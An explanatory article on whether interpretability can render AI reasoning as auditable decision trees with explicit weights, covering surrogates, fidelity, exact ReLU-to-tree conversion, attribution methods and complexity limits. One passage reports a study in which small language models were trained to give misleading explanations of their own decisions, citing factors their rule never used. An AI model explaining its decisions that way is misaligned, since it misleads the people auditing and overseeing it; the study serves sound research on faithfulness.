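# Can interpretability research turn an AI model's reasoning into auditable decision trees with explicit weights?

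## What an auditable decision tree with explicit weights would be

Interpretability is the effort to understand what a machine-learning model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Some people expect it to make an AI model's reasoning readable as a decision tree with explicit weights. The tree would list the tests the model applies, their order, and how much each consideration counts. An outsider, such as a regulator or a rejected job applicant whom the employer must by law give an explanation, could then audit a decision by working through it by hand to find the step that went wrong.

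People have used procedures of this kind for about a century. Modern language models compute very differently, and the words "weight" and "explanation" mean different things in the two settings.

### Trees, scorecards and layered weights

A decision tree applies one test after another, following the branch for each answer until it reaches a leaf, which gives the decision. An employer shortlisting applicants might first test whether each one holds a licence for the work. Applicants without one go to a leaf marked "reject", and for everyone else the next test is whether the post is senior. Trees suit tabular data, where each column (such as age or number of past strokes) means something on its own. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommend them particularly for categories that interact in complicated ways.

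A scorecard adds up fixed points for each consideration present and compares the total with a threshold. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, notes that the points can be negative and lists credit risk and health records among the uses. *FasterRisk* (2022) traces the form back to Burgess's work in criminal justice, which gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to estimate their chance of succeeding on parole. One of the paper's own examples, for lesions in breast scans, gives 4 points for an irregular shape and 2 for a spiky margin, and subtracts 5 for a well-defined margin. Practitioners like scorecards because they need only addition, but a medical author quoted in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) concedes that the rounded points are less precise than the regression formula behind them.

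The employer's procedure combines the two forms. Once the tree has established that the applicant has a licence and whether the post is senior, it scores experience, references and a written test between 0 and 1, multiplies each score by a weight, and shortlists anyone whose total reaches 0.5. The weights differ by branch:

| Consideration | Applicant's score | Weight for a senior post | Weight for a junior post |
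|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| References | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Written test | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.71 | 0.43 |

The same person gets onto the shortlist for the senior post but not for the junior one. The employer's rule is a layered weighting, a scheme in which earlier tests decide which considerations count later and by how much. A decision weight is how much one consideration counts towards a decision, and in a layered scheme it can differ between branches. The written test counts for 0.1 in one branch and 0.5 in the other. Averaging the two columns would give weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a rule the employer never uses. That rule would give this applicant 0.57 for either post and wrongly shortlist them for the junior one.

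Checking is easy with the real weights. The applicant fell 0.07 short for the junior post, and the written test carries half the weight, so a test score of 0.34 instead of 0.2 would have been enough.

### How a language model computes instead

Nothing laid out like that table exists inside the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. These are neural networks, mostly of a design called the transformer, and their basic operation is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model first turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the standard design, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it, each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a second module that transforms the information at each position. Both add their output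 to a running total:

new list = old list + attention output + output of the second module

After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again. Writing a verdict followed by a paragraph of reasons means running it a hundred or more times.

The model's parameters are the learned numbers that govern all this. A neuron is a computing unit that multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function (in the simplest case, one that replaces negative sums with zero). The output is the neuron's activation, which has one value for each position in the input. Parameters stay fixed once training has ended, but activations change with every text.

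Machine-learning researchers often call a neural network's parameters "weights", but these differ from the decision weights in the right-hand columns of the hiring table. A decision weight is how much a consideration that a person can name counts towards one kind of outcome, whereas a parameter belongs to a connection between two units. The network uses the same parameter whether the text is a job application or a recipe, and the parameter's effect on any one output depends on the activations it multiplies and on later computation. Large models have billions of parameters, and publishing them all would not tell an applicant how much the written test counted. Single neurons don't match nameable considerations much better, since many respond to several unrelated concepts. This may be because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping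 them.

Attention modules also produce numbers called weights, computed anew for each text, which show how strongly one position in the text draws on another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to read these as decision weights. The researchers asked models yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleted one sentence at a time, and measured how much the odds of "yes" changed. Attention patterns were very similar across five open models, with a median r² of 0.904 (r² is the share of variation in one quantity that another accounts for). But one model's attention accounted for almost none of the variation in how much each deletion changed another model's odds of "yes", with a median r² of 0.005.

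### Looking inside and watching from outside

The deletion experiment is an example of behavioural interpretability, which varies a model's inputs and observes its outputs without examining its internals. To estimate the weight on the written test, a researcher could submit the same application twenty times, changing only the test score. Mechanistic interpretability studies the model's activations and the parameters that produce them, and usually involves changing an activation to see how the output responds.

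Access often determines whether a study can examine a model's internals or only its behaviour. Most users of commercial models can see only the text and, at best, a few token probabilities. But internals matter because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models that behave identically on every test may compute their answers differently, one from a sound general rule and the other from a shortcut that will fail later. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns against overstating the division between behavioural and internal study, since behavioural data often suggest which mechanism to look for. That seems right for trees with weights, because the size of a weight describes how outputs respond to inputs, while the order of the tree's tests is a claim about steps inside the model.

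### Fidelity and faithfulness

Researchers often explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one, a surrogate model, to imitate it. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate, or any other explanation or fitted rule, gives the same output as the model. Where the outputs are probabilities, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) instead measures disagreement, as an average squared difference,

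D = E[(g(X) − f(X))²]

where f(X) is the model's probability for input X, g(X) is the surrogate's, and E is the average over a stated collection of inputs. A smaller D means higher fidelity. Neither version measures whether the model is right: a surrogate that copies every mistake scores perfectly. The choice of inputs also matters a good deal. If a model rejects 95% of applicants, the rule "reject everyone" has 95% fidelity, which is one reason that some of the researchers whom *Unifying VXAI* (2025) reviews calculate fidelity separately for each class of outcome.

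Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names the factors and steps that produced the output. High fidelity does not guarantee it. Suppose every licensed applicant in the employer's files also belongs to a professional association, and no unlicensed applicant does. A surrogate that tests for membership will agree with the licence test on every file, so its fidelity is 100%, but it gives the wrong reason for the decisions. The error would show up if someone applied with a licence but no membership.

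In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) discusses models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history, but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate such a model well with a rule that predicts arrest because the person is black. A judge who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, found that its own model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. She also objects that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that nobody can tell which people those are.

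A language model can also give an unfaithful explanation of its own decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to make yes-or-no decisions according to decision trees the researchers had chosen, so the true rule was known. In one illustration, the answer is "yes" because oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70. A model trained to explain its decisions faithfully gives those reasons, while one trained to give misleading explanations also answers "yes" but cites an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score, none of which the rule uses.

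Researchers can measure how often models agree on answers but not on reasons. Across pairs drawn from eleven models, Chlenski and colleagues found a median r² of 0.718 between the models' answers but only 0.451 between the effects of deleting the same sentences. The gap shrank when they accounted for the correct answer and reversed on questions that both models got right, so some of the agreement on answers comes from both models knowing the correct one.

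### Three versions of the claim

The claim that interpretability can turn a model's reasoning into a decision tree can mean at least three things, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

The most modest version of the claim is that researchers can write down a readable rule for a narrow classifier, a model that makes one kind of decision from a limited set of inputs. One good reason for optimism is Rudin's report that three rules using only age and number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Those rules could replace COMPAS, but they don't show what it computes. The planted trees are closer to the claim because they describe trained networks. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of test cases, but they do not claim that the networks store the rule as an explicit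 tree.

A second version would give a readable trace of how a large model reached a single decision. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, call this a local explanation. In one standard formulation, the researcher looks for a simple function that closely matches the model on inputs near the one in question, with a penalty for complexity. Another approach follows the activity of the model's internal parts on one prompt. For the hiring procedure, a trace would read: licence held, post senior, 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.71, shortlist. This trace would be correct but would not show the weights for junior posts.

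The most ambitious version is a readable account of everything a large model does. Some research falls between this and the single trace. Barez and colleagues describe work on circuits, which are parts of a network and their connections. These circuits account for one capability, such as comparing two numbers, across many prompts. A complete account would need to cover every capability and how they combine. Researchers have not settled what such an account should look like. Rudin, who argues that simple models suffice for many high-stakes problems, said of large language models that "we don't know what interpretability means for them" in an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026).

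### What an account has to pass

A tidy tree is persuasive even when it is inaccurate, so an auditor needs ways to detect a bad one. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging mechanistic claims: the match between importance scores and real effects, completeness, stability, causal validity, and usability. A decision tree with weights has six requirements.

- Readable units: each test and each consideration must mean something to the person checking, and the same thing to different people. "Years of experience" passes. "Neuron 4,117 above 0.3" does not.
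- Completeness: the account must include everything that made a substantial difference. If the model also counts the applicant's postcode, a table with three weights misleads even when all three are accurate.
- Causal faithfulness: an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to an input or an internal activation, must have the effect that the account predicts. Raising the written test by 0.1 should add 0.05 to the total for a junior post and 0.01 for a senior one. For internal parts, researchers disable the part and see how much performance goes. If a model scores 90% on a task and 30% with the part disabled, the part's necessity score is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67.
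- Agreement on new inputs: the account must predict decisions on cases that nobody used to build it, unusual ones included.
- Stability: a second analysis with different random settings, or with an application reworded but unchanged in meaning, must give the same tree and nearly the same weights.
- A size a person can check: somebody with reasonable time must be able to follow it.

A small tree is harder to make complete, and size is the requirement people most often assume trees meet automatically. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) rates shallow trees among the easiest models to follow by hand, with logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) in the middle and neural networks far behind, but this ranking is a judgment, not an experimental result. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) tested the requirement by asking people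 to work out the response from the explanation, verify a suggested response, and say whether a change to the inputs would make that suggestion right or wrong. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and it distinguishes the size of the whole model from the length of one path through it. A full tree that applies d tests to every case contains 2^d − 1 tests. The hiring example applies two tests, so its tree contains at most three. With twenty tests per case, a full tree contains 1,048,575. An auditor could still check one applicant's path in a few minutes, but could not realistically read the whole tree.

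## What mathematics says about converting a network into a tree with weights

A program can convert many neural networks into exactly equivalent decision trees. The conversion works when the function inside every unit is made of straight-line pieces. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero. But the tree is often far too large to read, and the weights at its leaves are only one of several reasonable measures of what mattered in a decision.

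### From units to branches and leaves

A ReLU unit is on when its sum is positive, and it then passes that sum to the next layer. Otherwise it is off and passes on zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network only multiplies by fixed parameters and adds, so its output is a linear formula in the inputs. The conversion turns each unit's state into a test and puts one linear formula at each leaf.

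Take a network with two inputs and two units:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Its tree has four leaves:

| Is x₁ + x₂ above 1? | Is x₁ above x₂? | Formula at the leaf | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2x₂ − 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Yes | No | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | x₂ − x₁ | −1 | 1 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4, both answers are yes, and the leaf gives 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. In the network, the first unit outputs 0.3 and the second 0.5, and the difference is also −0.2. The tree and the network agree on every possible input, so fidelity is 100%. The tree's tests come from the network's own units, so it also avoids the mistake of the surrogate that tested for membership of a professional association.

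The result is a layered weighting like the employer's. Raising x₁ raises the output in one branch, lowers it in another and has no effect in the other two. The average weight on x₁ is zero, so averaging would mislead here too.

In a deeper network, the tests in later layers depend on the answers to earlier ones. Suppose a third unit takes y and outputs ReLU(y). On the branch where both earlier answers are yes, its test is whether 2x₂ − 1 is positive, and the answer can be yes or no. On each of the other three branches, the earlier answers determine the result. For example, one branch tests whether x₂ − x₁ is positive, but x₁ is greater than x₂ everywhere on that branch, so the answer is always no. Only five of the eight combinations of states for the three units can therefore occur.

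The general recipe uses one matrix per layer. If W₀, W₁ and so on hold the parameters of successive layers, then

D₀ = W₀, and Dᵢ = Wᵢ Aᵢ Dᵢ₋₁

where Aᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in layer i that is on and a 0 for each that is off. (An extra input fixed at 1 takes care of constants such as the −1 above.) Each row of Dᵢ gives the coefficients, in terms of the original inputs, for one test in the next layer. The last matrix holds the weights at the leaf.

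Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass published an exact algorithm of this kind in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) and noted that the tree grows exponentially with the network. Aytekin extended the idea to other designs, including networks for images and sequences, in *Neural networks are decision trees* (2022). *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proved that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree, and added that the challenge is to find and store all the regions. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gave an algorithm for exactly converting networks that choose an action by scoring each one and taking the highest.

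These trees are harder to audit than the employer's for two reasons. First, most tests combine several inputs. A test in a converted hiring network might be whether 0.37 × experience − 1.12 × references + 0.08 × written test exceeds 0.21. Anyone can do the arithmetic, but the combination has no name, and an applicant could hardly dispute it. Second, the order of the tests is partly arbitrary. Units in the same layer work in parallel, so the conversion can list them in any order. A layer of eight units allows 40,320 equally correct orders. Only the order of the layers reflects steps in the network.

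### What happened when researchers built the trees

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed version, an algorithm called RENTT. It runs a dataset through the network, records which combinations of on and off units occur, and builds only the branches for those combinations. In tests on two simple formulas and seven standard datasets, the tree always had the same error or accuracy as the network.

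| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃ | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| Grading wines from chemical analyses | 13 | 12 | 68 |
| Predicting Californian house prices | 8 | 12 | 159 |
| Rating cars as acceptable or not | 6 | 12 | 398 |
| Predicting which trees cover a plot of land | 54 | 96 | 7,638,684 |

The first row shows that the size of the tree reflects how the network is built as well as what it computes. A person could write that row's formula with three weights, but the tree for a network that learned it almost perfectly has 48 nodes.

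The car tree is about as large as anyone could check. Following one car through it means working out up to twelve weighted sums of six numbers each, then a formula for each of the four ratings, which is tedious but possible. The forest tree is too large to check, although its network, with 96 hidden units, is tiny by current standards. The tree has about thirteen nodes for each of the 581,012 plots in the data. Since it has roughly a hundred levels and can't get narrower on the way down, it must end in more than 70,000 leaves. Each leaf's formula therefore covers fewer than nine plots on average.

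Explaining a single decision doesn't require the whole tree. An analyst can run the network once, note which units are on and multiply out the matrices to get the exact weights for that input. This achieves the second version of the claim, a readable trace of one decision, at least for small networks with meaningful inputs. However, these weights apply only while every unit stays in its current state. In the two-unit example, the weight on x₁ is 0 at (0.9, 0.4) but becomes −1 when x₁ falls below 0.6.

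RENTT's trees are exact only for combinations that occurred in the data. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that a new case can produce a combination whose branch is missing. A program could add the branch, but it would need the original network. An auditor who received only the tree would sometimes find no path for an applicant, most likely when the applicant is unusual.

RENTT is much faster than the older algorithm by Nguyen and colleagues because it builds only the branches in use. In timing tests, its running time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for the older algorithm. Extrapolating the fitted lines to 10,000 hidden units gives 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory for RENTT, and around 6 × 10⁴⁹ years for the older algorithm. However, the timing datasets were small, with 150, 768 and 1,728 rows. A tree with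 at most one leaf per row can't have more than 1,728 leaves, however large the network, so these tests give little evidence of how running time would grow for networks that face more varied inputs.

Monke and colleagues work out the mathematics for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, but their program handles only fully connected networks, and they warn that image tasks may still be too large. For example, sliding 32 filters, each three pixels square, over an image 28 pixels square produces 26 × 26 × 32 = 21,632 units in the first layer alone, and every test would be a weighted sum of pixels. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, also lead to large trees because the depth of the tree is multiplied by the number of steps.

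### Smooth functions and attention

The tree can match the network exactly only if the functions inside the network are made of straight segments. Some networks instead use smooth functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve whose slope changes everywhere. A smooth function in the final step keeps the conversion exact, because a program can apply it to the leaf's result. A smooth function inside the network has to be approximated with straight segments, and each unit's test then has one branch per segment. Twelve ReLU units have at most 2¹², or 4,096, combinations of states, while twelve smooth units with ten segments each have up to 10¹², or a trillion.

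More segments make the tree more accurate but much larger. Doubling the number of segments per unit cuts each unit's worst error to about a quarter, because the error of a straight line approximating a smooth curve shrinks with the square of the line's length. But with n units, doubling also multiplies the number of possible segment combinations by 2ⁿ.

Attention breaks exactness in a different way. It computes a score for each position in the text, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to average information from those positions. Both the shares and the information depend on the input, so the computation multiplies one function of the input by another. In the simplest case, one position has score x and value x, and the other has score 0 and value 0. The output is

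x · eˣ / (eˣ + 1)

The effect of a small increase in x is 0.50 per unit at x = 0, 0.93 at x = 1 and 1.09 at x = 2. The weight on x isn't constant over any range of inputs, so no finite tree with linear formulas at its leaves can match attention exactly. An analyst can fix the attention shares at their values for one text, which makes this step linear for that text. Attribution graphs, which diagram how internal features influence one another on a single prompt, use this method. It leaves out how the input determined the shares.

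A language model can trivially be written as an exact decision tree. The tree could test the first token of the text, then the second, and so on, and store the model's output at each leaf. With 50,000 possible tokens, a tree for ten-token texts would need about 10⁴⁷ leaves. It would be a lookup table, and nobody would learn anything from it about the model's reasoning. The existence of an exact tree is therefore weak evidence that a large model's reasoning can be made auditable.

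### How many leaves a tree needs

A network of n ReLU units has at most 2ⁿ combinations of states, so its tree has at most 2ⁿ leaves. The true number can be far lower when there are few inputs. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer divides the plane along a straight line, and n lines divide a plane into at most

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

regions. For 30 units this is 1 + 30 + 435 = 466, compared with a ceiling of 1,073,741,824. With d inputs, the maximum for one layer is the sum of the binomial coefficients from "n choose 0" to "n choose d". Thirty units on ten inputs can produce up to 53,009,102 regions, and with 30 or more inputs the full ceiling is possible.

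Classifiers that use a few columns from a table benefit from this, which helps explain why most of the trees Monke and colleagues built were small. Language models don't benefit, because they represent each token as a list of thousands of numbers.

For some functions, an ordinary decision tree, in which each test looks at one input, must be enormous. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so every path through the tree must test every bit. A tree for 20 bits therefore needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, regardless of the order of the tests.

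A small network computes the same function easily. Let s be the number of ones among the 20 bits. Then parity equals

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2 ReLU(s − 19)

which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, and so on as s increases. One layer of 20 units is enough.

Converting this network gives a small tree with 21 leaves. The network's units switch on in order as s, the number of ones, grows, so only 21 combinations of active units can occur, one for each value of s from 0 to 20. Each test in the tree compares s with a threshold, and a well-chosen sequence of tests settles any case in at most five steps. The size of a tree depends heavily on which tests its builder allows. A tree that tests single bits needs over a million leaves to compute the same function, while a tree that can test whether s is odd needs only two.

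Testing weighted sums doesn't always help so much. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) designed networks whose outputs are constant within each region, and proved that these correspond to trees whose tests are weighted sums. In their design, M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves, because the branches share parameters that a written-out tree has to repeat. Converting such a network into a tree can therefore make it longer and harder for an auditor to read.

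### Finding the shortest explanation

An auditor may not need the whole tree if someone can extract a short sufficient reason for a decision from the network. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are. In the employer's procedure, having no licence is a sufficient reason for rejection because no reference or test score can change the result.

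*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is to answer questions like this about models with yes-or-no inputs. For a scorecard, which is a single weighted sum with a threshold, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy because the time needed grows only as a power of the model's size. For decision trees the problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every case would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one. The problem is harder still for networks with several layers, where even checking a proposed reason is difficult because it means ruling out a different decision for every setting of the remaining inputs.

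Other questions are easier to answer with trees. A computer can quickly check a proposed reason for a tree's decision, or find the fewest facts about an applicant that would have to change to alter it. Both problems are hard for multilayer networks. This is a sound mathematical argument for preferring trees, but the time needed grows with the size of the tree, so converting a network into a tree with 2⁹⁶ leaves and then searching that tree saves no time.

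Similar obstacles apply to circuits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham examined the search for the smallest part of a network that reproduces a given behaviour. Many versions of the problem are NP-hard or worse, and many remain hard even when an approximately smallest circuit would do. Some looser goals are manageable. For example, a computer can efficiently find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and has at least one necessary part, though it may also have many unnecessary ones.

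These worst-case results mean that a company can't promise regulators the shortest explanation for every decision of every network. They don't rule out fast methods for the networks people actually train, and solvers often handle large instances of NP-complete problems in industry.

In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, one of the foundations of this field. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true. It stated that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI disproved it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the algorithm doesn't extend to NP problems in general and is still far too slow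 to give subexponential methods for all of them.

NP-hardness never depended on the exponential time hypothesis, so the classifications by Barceló and colleagues and the NP-hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues stand. The counts for regions and for parity also stand, because they concern the size of a tree, not the time it takes to find one. Other results by Adolfi and colleagues, on problems that stay hard even when quantities such as the size of the circuit are small, are less secure. They rest on a separate assumption about problems such as finding k points in a network that are all connected to one another. The exponential time hypothesis implied this assumption and was a main reason for believing it. Fortnow points out that the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false, so the assumption may well still be true.

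### Several correct weights for one decision

Even a small, exact tree does not settle what "the weight of a consideration" means. Suppose an employer shortlists only applicants who have both a licence and good references. If an applicant has both, removing either one takes them off the shortlist, so measuring by removal gives each consideration a weight of 1. The weights add up to 2, although the total effect is only 1.

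Now suppose that either a licence or good references would be enough to secure the place. Removing one changes nothing because the other is still enough, so both get a weight of 0, although together they explain the whole decision.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, fix the total. They start from a baseline in which no consideration is present, add the considerations one at a time, and record how much each changes the result. The Shapley value is the average change over every possible order:

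φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the output when only the considerations in S are present, n is the total number of considerations, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Under the "both" rule, the licence adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. Under the "either" rule this is reversed, so the licence averages one half under each rule.

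| Rule | Effect of removing one | Effect of adding one to nothing | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and references | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Licence or references | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values add up correctly, but they are the same for both rules. The difference between the rules matters to the applicant, who must keep both qualifications under the first but can safely lose one under the second. The values in the removal column do differ between the rules, but they don't add up correctly. An auditor can get all of this information from the rule itself, but not from any single column.

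The two-unit network from earlier has the same ambiguity. At x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.4 the output is −0.2. With zero as the baseline for both inputs, the following answers are all exact:

| What the weight measures | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output per unit of a small increase | 0 | 2 |
| Leaf weight times the input's value | 0 | 0.8 |
| Change caused by having the input instead of zero | −0.2 | 0.7 |
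| Shapley value | −0.55 | 0.35 |

Depending on the question, x₁ doesn't matter, matters a little, or matters more than x₂. The Shapley value is large because it includes the case where x₂ is zero, and in that case raising x₁ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the output by 0.9. A different baseline would change the last two rows.

Two widely used tools, SHAP and LIME, estimate weights for models too complicated to analyse by hand. SHAP approximates Shapley values because calculating them exactly requires a result for every subset of the inputs. LIME explains a single case by fitting a weighted sum or other simple function near it. The weights LIME produces depend on the size of the neighbourhood used for the fit. Very close to (0.9, 0.4), the weights would be near 0 and 2, but a fit over a wider neighbourhood would blend several leaves.

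Monke and colleagues used their exact trees to test LIME, SHAP and the related method BreakDown. They treated each input's value times its leaf weight as its true contribution, then measured how far each method's estimate was from it, as a percentage of the average size of the contributions. The gaps ranged from 153% to 549% on the formulas and the datasets with numerical outcomes, and from 1,696% to 10,379% for classification. They conclude that such methods fail to reproduce known correct explanations and need careful handling.

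The percentages exaggerate the problem. On the formula 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, SHAP differed from the tree by 383%, but the researchers attribute most of this to different starting points. SHAP measures contributions from the model's average prediction, whereas the tree measures them from zero. Suppose x₁ averages 0.1 and is 0.3 in this case. The tree credits x₁ with 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and SHAP credits it with 4 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.8. Both use the correct weight of 4. Once the starting point is taken into account, SHAP and BreakDown also match the tree on the other formula, the absolute value of x. LIME's results instead levelled off into plateaus whose shape depended on its settings.

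Part of the larger gap in classification probably comes from a difference in units. The tree's leaves give a raw score, which the network's last step turns into a probability. In the car data, the average contribution of the purchase price is 6.43, but a probability can change by at most 1. If the other methods were applied to probabilities, their numbers would be much smaller whether or not they were accurate.

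In a separate test, the researchers applied each explanation method to the network and then to its equivalent tree, which ought to produce the same weights. On three of the four classification datasets reported for this test, the weights differed by 150% to 278%. Some difference is expected from LIME and SHAP because they rely on random samples. But BreakDown fixes inputs one at a time and records how the average prediction changes, so two models with identical outputs should get identical weights. Its weights still differed by 226% on the iris data. Most likely, the tree and the network gave different outputs on the artificial inputs that BreakDown creates, since RENTT's trees are guaranteed to match the network only for combinations of states that occurred in the data. The differences may therefore come from a gap in the trees as much as from a fault in the explanation methods.

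*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, provides firmer evidence against relying on these methods. Its theorems cover methods whose weights add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and whose weights for a sum of two models are the sum of the weights for each. These include SHAP and integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up slopes along a path from a baseline input. For model families as flexible as neural networks, their weights can be no better than random guessing for predicting how the model responds to changes near the case in question, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the output.

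In the two-unit network, for example, lowering x₁ slightly would not change the output, although its Shapley value of −0.55 suggests that the output would rise. The Shapley value depends partly on the model's behaviour at distant points, where a flexible network can behave differently than it does near the input being explained.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest first deciding what the user wants to know and then testing the model directly. If a rejected applicant asks whether a better test score would have helped, the employer can raise the score and run the model again. This seems the best way to handle the fact that weights are not unique. An audit requirement for "the weight of each factor" is incomplete unless it specifies a change and a baseline. The effect of that change is then definite, though it may differ from case to case.

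### Several circuits for one behaviour

The ambiguity remains even when we look inside a network, because the single computation that took place can be simplified in different ways. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to search exhaustively. They found many circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour. A single circuit often had several logical interpretations, and several algorithms could be matched to the same network. These rival explanations passed the usual tests, so the tests couldn't be used to single one out as the real one.

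The most demanding of those tests comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a correct description of a network. An analyst proposes an algorithm with intermediate steps, such as the weighted total in the hiring example, and specifies which of the network's activations correspond to each step. The analyst then runs the network on two applicants and copies the activations for "weighted total" from the first run into the second. If the description is right, the network's decision on the second applicant should match the algorithm's decision using the first applicant's total. The score is the share of swaps in which the two decisions match.

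Whether a network matches an algorithm depends on which mappings the analyst may use between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. This is because different inputs normally produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from its activations and compute the required step itself, so the analyst attributes the mapping's computation to the network.

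They also showed the problem in practice, using language models with random parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The models had learned nothing and couldn't do the task, but flexible mappings between them and an algorithm for the task still got a perfect score on the swaps. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the algorithm, unless the mapping is simple.

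To address this, many researchers allow only linear mappings, which can pick out a direction in the activations but can't compute much on their own. Researchers can also run the same procedure on an untrained network, where it should fail. Both precautions help, but the first assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, which the theory can't establish. If a network stores a consideration nonlinearly, a linear mapping will miss it.

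How serious the remaining ambiguity is depends on what the auditor wants. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation must be unique or only needs to predict what the network will do and show how to change it. For a narrow classifier, two trees that make the same predictions under every relevant change are equally good for checking decisions. The ambiguity matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model is following a hidden rule in situations nobody has tested.

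The mathematical limits are least restrictive for trees that test concepts instead of raw inputs or sums of them. In the parity example, a tree that tests the number of ones can be much smaller, and it reflects what the network computes because every unit in the formula compares that number with a threshold. For a trained model, researchers have to discover which concepts it uses and show that changing them changes the output as the tree predicts. No theorem guarantees that such concepts exist or that people would recognise them.

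## Experiments that fit trees and scorecards to trained models

Trees that exactly reproduce a model are usually too large to read, so researchers often fit a small surrogate model instead. These surrogates now match some small language-model classifiers on about 90% of decisions. There is much weaker evidence that they reflect how the classifiers actually reach those decisions.

### How to fit a surrogate

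Suppose a researcher wants to fit a tree or scorecard to a hiring model and has 2,000 past applications. She runs 1,500 of them through the model and records each output, "shortlist" or "reject". A tree-fitting program finds the test that best separates the two outputs, splits the applications by that test, and repeats the search within each group until the tree reaches a size limit. A scorecard-fitting program looks for the point values that best reproduce the outputs. The researcher then runs the other 500 applications through both the model and the surrogate. If they agree on 460, the surrogate's fidelity is 92%, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points.

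Fidelity has been a standard measure for decades. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* describes an influential 1995 framework that lists fidelity first among four criteria for judging extracted rules.

### From TREPAN to trees over image parts

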